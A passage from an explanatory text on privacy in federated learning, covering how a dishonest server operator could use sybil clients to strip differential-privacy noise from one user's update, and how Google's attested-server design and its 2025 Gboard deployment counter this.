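Demanding proof that the other clients computed their updates correctly and added their noise doesn't protect Ana either. If the operator runs those clients, it knows what they sent, including the noise, and can subtract it. Ana needs to know whether the other participants belong to the operator.

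A participant could use a registry of client keys to check whether the other clients are real, but only if the operator doesn't control the registry. Boenisch and colleagues point out that a dishonest server can register its sybils before training begins. If an independent issuer runs the registry, the operator has to get its fakes past the same checks as any other attacker. That seems workable for ten hospitals that know one another, since each can read the list and would notice nine unfamiliar names, but a phone user can't judge a list of a billion keys.

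An independent registry also doesn't stop the operator from choosing who takes part in which round. An operator that has registered even 99 sybils can put all of them in Ana's round. A random draw that clients can verify would prevent this. An operator with a tenth of the identities would then get about five of the 50 places on average, fewer than the ten with which it gained nothing in the experiment. Other designs let clients decide when to join, but Boenisch and colleagues note that these are considerably more complicated to run.

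A dishonest operator may not need sybils. Boenisch and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the server sends different models to different clients, so that everyone except the victim returns an update of zero. Distributed noise still protects against that attack, because the other clients are honest and add their share of the noise.

### Letting clients check the server

Google's answer is to turn remote attestation around, so that the phone checks the server. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe a system in which the server's calculations run inside trusted execution environments, the isolated hardware described in the previous section. An upload goes through these steps:

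1. The phone receives a public key from the "ledger", a program that controls access to all uploaded data. It checks an attestation that the ledger runs the expected code in suitable hardware.
2. It checks that a public, tamper-resistant log contains the ledger's code and a policy, which lists every calculation that may use the data.
3. It encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads both.
4. The ledger releases the decryption key only to programs that the policy names and that also run in attested hardware.
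5. These programs combine the data of many phones and add noise. The operator receives only the result.

The ledger also records how often each calculation has used the data. Otherwise an operator could repeat the calculation with fresh noise and average the noise away. The system also has to prevent an operator from copying Ana's upload a hundred times and presenting the copies as a hundred users, since her data would then count a hundred times as much and the noise would no longer be enough to hide it.

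This makes the operator's sybils useless for spying, even though they can still join, because the full noise goes into the sum no matter who the other clients are. Eichner and colleagues require that a phone be able to verify its protection even if every other user is fake. The next table compares the three ways of adding noise, again with 100 clients, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $c = 1$.

| Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum, all clients honest | Noise in the sum, 99 operator sybils |
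|---|---|---|
| Each client adds a share | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Each client adds the full amount | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Attested server | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attested server gives Ana the same protection as local noise without degrading the model. It might also ease the conflict between privacy and content-based defenses. A program inside the protected hardware can process individual updates that the operator never sees, so in principle it could take their median or compare them with a trusted reference. The policy would have to allow this in advance, and the defenses would still fail against a majority of sybils.

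Google put the system into production in Gboard in 2025 to find words that many people type but that are missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method, in which each phone added its own noise, took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users.

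The privacy guarantee improved as well. In differential privacy, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ means that one device's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Against a server that looked at individual uploads, the old method guaranteed an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per device per day, a factor of about 22,000. The new one guarantees an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3$ per device per week, a factor of 3. This deployment counted words rather than training a model, but Van Overveldt and Ramage expected to use the same technique for Gboard's model training soon.

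The guarantee depends on the security of the hardware. Eichner and colleagues leave out attacks by someone with physical access to the processors, as well as side channels, which reveal secrets through such things as timing or patterns of memory access. A data center's operator is well placed to try both. The researchers hope to add cryptographic protection later, so that a hardware flaw alone would not expose the data.

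Ordinary users also can't carry out the checks themselves and depend on the app, which usually comes from the same company as the server. Boenisch and colleagues therefore recommend that such apps be open source. Google has published the server code that affects privacy and invites outside researchers to inspect it, but a user who distrusts Google still has to rely on someone to confirm that the phone's keyboard performs the checks before uploading anything.
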